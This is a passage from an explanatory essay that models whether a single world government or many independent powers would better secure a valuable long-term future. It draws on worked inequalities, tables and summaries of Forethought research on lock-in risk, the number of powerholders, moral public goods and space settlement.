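A code that no ruler enforces can be hard to change. Even if all ten powers came to think that it punished the wrong things, the first to stop punishing them would lose its trading partners, so the powers would have to agree to switch on the same day. A world assembly could correct the same mistake with one vote, but if it refused, nobody could force it to.

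## Do the savings outweigh the risk of locking in bad values?

Whether a singleton is worth its risks depends on how many resources it would save, how likely it is to lock in bad values, and how much good would come from the remaining resources in each kind of world. One inequality can combine these estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | Share of resources that the best attainable decentralized order would lose to conflict waste |
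| x | Chance that the decentralized order ends in total catastrophe |
| s | Share of resources that the singleton would spend on keeping order, beyond what separate states would spend |
| q | Chance that the singleton locks in bad values |
| G, B | Value per unit of resources under a good singleton and a bad one |
| D | Value per unit of resources under the decentralized order |

A singleton is better on average when

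(1 − s)·[(1 − q)·G + q·B] > (1 − x)·(1 − w)·D.

A value of 1 means the best use of resources that anyone could realistically achieve. Zero is no better than an empty universe, and a negative value is worse than an empty universe. A singleton that accidentally killed everyone would count towards q, with B at zero.

D is an average over every society in the decentralized order. If dictators permanently held a tenth of the stars and did nothing worthwhile with them, while everyone else reached 1, D would be 0.9.

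Solving the inequality for q gives the highest chance of bad lock-in at which a singleton still breaks even:

highest acceptable q = [G − (1 − x)(1 − w)·D / (1 − s)] / (G − B).

### Working the cases

In the baseline case, conflict waste is 5%, the singleton has no overhead, and independent powers never destroy everything. Resources produce equal value in both worlds (G = D = 1), and a bad singleton is worth nothing (B = 0). Each row below changes only the assumptions listed in it.

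| Change from the baseline | Highest acceptable chance of bad lock-in |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The singleton spends 3% on keeping order | about 2% |
| Independent powers waste 50% | 50% |
| A bad singleton is as bad as a good one is good (B = −1) | 2.5% |
| Independent powers have a 10% chance of total catastrophe | 14.5% |
| G is 0.6 and D is 0.3 | 52.5% |
| G is 0.3 and D is 0.6 | No chance is low enough |

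In the baseline case, the highest acceptable risk equals the waste that the singleton would end. It halves if B is −1, because each percentage point of risk then lowers the expected value twice as much. If a bad singleton were nine times as bad as a good one is good, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.5%.

If Caplan's 25% chance of totalitarianism in a united world is right, and such a regime would last forever, a singleton would be the better choice only in the rows with limits of 50% and 52.5%.

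Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a world government removes a danger but is still the worse choice. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that one of them will do so this century. A world government would end that risk, but it would also reduce moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. The expected value of the future would be 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

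The example leaves out waste from conflict. If independent powers would also waste 5% of their resources this way, they would be worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The world government would then be slightly better, as long as its chance of locking in something worthless stayed below 1%.

Forethought argues against Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule would make sense if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost perfect, since all the futures that avoided catastrophe would then be about equally good. Forethought finds such a split unlikely, because different groups may divide the stars and use their shares very differently, and the total value could then fall anywhere between the extremes.

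### Why value per unit can matter more than waste

If a singleton saved the 5% of resources that others would waste but used its resources 5% less well, it would gain nothing. G and D could easily differ by more than that. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. Forethought reports that he later raised his estimate to about 10% and now puts it at 5–10%.

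Suppose D is 0.1. With 5% waste, the decentralized order achieves 9.5% of what is possible. Ending all the waste would raise this to 10%, while using the same resources twice as well would raise it to 19%.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They measure value using gambles, so a future has half the value of the best one if it is as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction.

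"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy, free people live at peace in one solar system, with nature restored and hardly any suffering among animals. On many moral views, this future would still be seriously flawed. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilization that stays in one solar system misses nearly all of its potential. If digital minds matter morally, treating them as property could be a disaster even if they enjoyed their work. On some other views, giving them votes would be a disaster, because they could soon outnumber humans and replace human values.

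Future people could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Today, those who think only pleasure matters and those who also value knowledge and friendship can both support curing diseases. A civilization that could design minds would have to choose between these views. It might fill other star systems with beings in simple, permanent bliss, which the second group would see as a terrible waste. Those beings might never notice anything wrong, especially if they were designed to be content.

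To illustrate how one flaw could ruin a future, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat a future's value as the product of its scores on several dimensions, each between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on five dimensions is worth about 0.59. If one of those scores drops to 0.1, the future is worth less than 0.07. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

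This result depends largely on multiplying the scores. If the value of a future were their average instead, the typical future would be worth 0.5. It is also unclear how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary good ones. In a survey cited by Forethought, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by years of nothing much, which suggests they don't think that experience is a thousand times better than those moments. Human intuitions may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel, and Forethought remains agnostic.

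A future with a low score could still be vastly better than the present, even with only a hundred-thousandth of the possible value, as a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out.

Even if only a narrow range of values would lead to a good future, that doesn't by itself favour either one ruler or many. Suppose any ruler has a 10% chance of pursuing the right values, and rulers don't trade. One ruler of everything has a 10% chance of creating a perfect future. If ten rulers each hold a tenth of the stars, on average one of them pursues the right values. The expected value is 10% of a perfect future's value in both cases. The two arrangements differ in expected value only if the choice between them affects who rules, what rulers learn from each other, or what deals they can make.

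Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead all rulers to the same correct conclusions. People today agree mainly about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth, and they have done little moral reflection. If reflection moved people's views in random steps, the average distance between two people's views would grow with the square root of the time spent reflecting, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

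### When extra resources add less and less

The inequality assumes that twice the resources do twice as much good, which not everyone accepts. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of bad lock-in under three assumptions, with the other numbers at their baseline. The last column treats every tenfold increase in resources as equally valuable, from one star to 10²² stars.

| Conflict waste | Value proportional to resources | Value proportional to their square root | Every tenfold increase equally valuable |
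|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 68% | 4.5% |

On the view in the last column, even ending a war that would destroy half the universe would not justify a 2% chance of permanent tyranny.

Returns to humanity's resources may diminish less in practice than in theory. The universe is probably so large, with so many other civilizations in it, that humanity can make only a small difference to its total value. People who think this total has an upper limit should therefore treat value as if it were proportional to humanity's resources, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Returns diminish sharply only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is fairly low.

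Doubling the number of people in torment seems to make things about twice as bad, even though a utopia twice the size may not be twice as good. Suppose a good society around one star already achieves half of all possible value, and one star devoted to suffering does equal harm. If goods and harms count separately, a civilization of 10²² stars that devotes even one to suffering can never achieve more than half of the possible value.

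People who hold such a view should worry much less about military budgets than about cruel dictators and threats that someone carries out. B could be enormously negative under a bad singleton, but a single cruel society could also ruin a decentralized order. The better order would be the one less likely to produce vast suffering, regardless of how much it saved. Forethought notes that this kind of view may also imply that human extinction would be good, since even a minuscule chance of the worst future could outweigh everything good. Many people will see that as a reason to doubt the view.

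Anyone unsure which view is right has to put the views on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. *No Easy Eutopia* compares a cautious option with an ambitious one.

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The ambitious option resembles a singleton that could turn out very well or very badly. If value is proportional to resources and the worst dystopia is as bad as the best future is good, the ambitious option is worth 0.6 and the cautious one about 0.05. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the cautious option is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one still 0.6. On a third view, the good is limited but the worst dystopia is 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good. A simple average of all three views puts the ambitious option far below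 extinction. Forethought describes other reasonable ways to set the scale. One makes the two options about equal, and another favours the ambitious one.

### One powerholder, ten thousand or a million

A powerholder is a person or group with a real share of control over how future resources are used. A singleton can have one powerholder or billions, and a decentralized order can have as few as two. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) asks how many powerholders would be best.

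The model has three types of powerholder. Rare altruists, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing lives. Rivals want to use the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or an untouched wilderness. Everyone else is easygoing and cares mainly about living well near home.

Suppose someone auctions off the stars after AI has transformed the economy. The easygoing majority bids up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, leaving the distant galaxies cheap. Altruists and rivals divide those galaxies in proportion to their numbers, so if there are three altruists for every rival, the future achieves three quarters of its potential.

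Let a be the chance that a powerholder is an altruist, r the chance that they are a rival, and N the number of powerholders. The expected value of the future is then

a / (a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies. The fraction in front is the share altruists can expect if at least one does.

Forethought then adds destroyers, any one of whom reduces the value of everything to zero, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay or starting a ruinous race into space. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. The last column averages over that range, giving each power of ten equal weight.

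| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people | Average over Forethought's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | almost 0% | 22% |

A single ruler is almost certain to be easygoing and to leave the distant galaxies unused. With 10,000 powerholders, there is a good chance that at least one is an altruist. Beyond that number, adding people mostly makes the altruists' share more predictable, but each added person might be a destroyer.

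Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 if destroyers are a serious danger. If they aren't, it finds that adding more helps, up to about a million. It gives destroyers less weight than the other types because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. The other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and demand a verifiable commitment before letting anyone leave the solar system.

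More powerholders could also improve each other's thinking, because ten or a hundred equals can challenge one another, while a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. With up to about 10,000 powerholders, someone is more likely to develop the strongest case for a rare moral view, or to ask an AI to search every known view for insights the others have missed.

The figures depend heavily on how common altruists are. Forethought estimates this by multiplying rough guesses about how many people are strongly committed to doing good, how many of those would reflect in the right way, and how many would start from the right intuitions. The estimates range from one person in four to one in a million. The next table shows how much this range matters when there are no destroyers.

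| Altruists | Rivals | 1 powerholder | 10,000 powerholders | 1,000,000 powerholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 1% | 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first row, ten powerholders would be enough to bring the value to almost 50%. In the last row, rivals take nearly everything no matter how many people share power.

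The model also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. A hundred colleagues who seized power from inside one AI company would be much more alike, so they might provide little more diversity than a handful of strangers. The model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. It also assumes that resources never have diminishing returns according to the correct morality. Forethought thinks that correcting for these omissions would favour more powerholders, and its best guess is that the true optimum is above the model's range.

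Suppose a singleton has one randomly chosen ruler, while the alternative is 10,000 independent powerholders who can trade securely and include no destroyers. These results then give G = 0.0001 and D = 0.43, so the singleton is the worse option even if it has no other risk.

Suppose instead that a million people share control of a singleton, and that its police stop every destroyer. If the same people were independent powers, with an average of one destroyer per million, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%. With G and D both at 0.5 and 5% lost to conflict, the singleton would be better as long as its chance of bad lock-in was below about 65%. The number of people who control a singleton can therefore matter much more than what it saves on arms.

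### Goods that everyone values a little

If most people would rather have distant galaxies for themselves, a few altruists can't achieve much through an auction. But people with mostly selfish aims might still agree to pay for something they all value slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls this a moral public good. People value it for moral reasons, and everyone who cares about it benefits from its existence, whoever pays.

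Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilizations, and each values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilizations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all chose civilizations instead, each would get a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, so everyone would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

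In general, if people value the shared good m times as much as their private one, the deal benefits them only if more than 1/m people take part. Forethought also gives an example with $100 trillion in which people want some ordinary comforts, care a lot about their own simulations, and value the shared good only one five-billionth as much as the simulations.

| Who controls the money | Ordinary comforts | Own simulations | Shared good |
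|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up adds $10 billion to the shared good, so the good is worth paying for even though each person cares so little about it.

The difficulty is that everyone would prefer others to contribute. A contract could be designed to take effect only if everybody signed, but if each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance of failing to sign, it would have a 37% chance of taking effect. If 90% were enough, many people would hold out and hope that enough others signed. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the public good, since nobody would then expect them to contribute to it.

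Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Millions of independent societies that nobody could tax would struggle to pay for such goods, which is a reason for central authority unrelated to war.

A world government might not be necessary, though. Forethought would also accept a small number of governments. In the example above, the shared good needs at least 5 billion contributors. Ten governments with a billion citizens each would have to agree to contribute together, but that is much easier than getting 10 billion people to agree. If people valued their own simulations only a thousand times as much as the shared good, even a small country could pay for the good alone.

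The conclusion also depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money would do. If they kept doing this, neither sharing power nor coordinating would make a difference.

A single ruler could even give more to a shared good than a population would. If everyone wanted one unit of private goods before caring about anything else, a ruler would keep one unit and give away the rest, while 10 billion people would first use up 10 billion units. When people's private wants level off like this and they can't coordinate, spreading resources among them usually reduces what the shared good receives.

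People might also coordinate on bad goals. Someone who valued their nation's glory a hundred times as much as the good of humanity would rather deal with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people. A large majority could tax everyone to punish wrongdoers excessively. Forethought expects coordination to be good on the whole because most people's values don't directly conflict, but a singleton would leave a dissenting minority nowhere else to go.

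A ruler might also fund shared goods because of an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The ruler would take their own generosity as evidence that many similar minds elsewhere in the universe, too far away to contact, were being generous too. Forethought thinks this could make even a dictator willing to fund widely valued goods. But the dictator would have to accept an unusual theory of rational choice, so relying on this motive would be risky.

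### Which choice is harder to undo?

The inequality compares two futures as if people had to choose between them now. If they can wait, keeping both options open also has value. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either a singleton would be worth 0.8 and a decentralized order 0.2, or the reverse. Choosing today gives an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.8 if people choose after finding out which is better.

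The choice between a singleton and separate powers can become irreversible if a singleton makes its rule permanent or if independent powers scatter through space. While everyone lives in one solar system, separate powers can still agree to form a union. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* suggests that governments might bring distant resources home because they couldn't control colonies that far away, which would keep the option of a union open for longer.

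Pope, in *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, expects that past some threshold, the cost of spaceflight and changes in people's bodies would freeze key features of civilization. This need not be bad, since no later tyrant could easily gain control of all the colonies. But if the colonies discovered a danger that only a common authority could prevent, it would be too late to create one.

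The highest acceptable chance of bad lock-in depends on whether one colony could destroy the rest. The forum post *What to do in a vulnerable universe* puts the chance that galaxy-destroying dangers are real at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". Suppose that scattered colonies would eventually trigger any such disaster that was possible, and that a singleton could prevent it. With the other numbers at their baseline, the highest acceptable chance would be 24% at the low end of that range and 71.5% at the high end. For sceptics who think physics rules out such weapons, it would be 5%.

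JordanStone wants a system of governance in place before interstellar settlement begins. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every route to disaster, watch for them all, and be impossible to overthrow. JordanStone admits that this sounds authoritarian and that some of the requirements amount to a description of God. Building such a system to avoid an irreversible dispersal would also be irreversible, and any mistake in its values would spread with the settlers.

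Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* proposes starting with smaller steps towards an interplanetary federation, such as a World Space Agency. Members could revise these steps later, which might be impossible once one body had an unbreakable monopoly of force.

The first launch might not be the point of no return. JordanStone expects early ships to be slow enough for later ones to overtake, and their crews may be in no hurry to travel on to other stars. A later mission could invite them to join a common system. The settlers might refuse, and if a star system is easy to defend, nobody could force them to join.

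Forecasters on Metaculus give a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission, with a one in four chance of it happening by 2116. AI could bring the date much closer. Forethought suggests an explicitly temporary ban on claiming or settling resources in space.

Ord estimates that a century's delay would put only one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of reach. The bigger drawback of waiting is that something might go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a century of further thought would reduce the chance of a ruinous permanent choice from 10% to 8%. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it added less than about a 2% risk of catastrophe, including the risk that someone would use the time to seize control or launch first.
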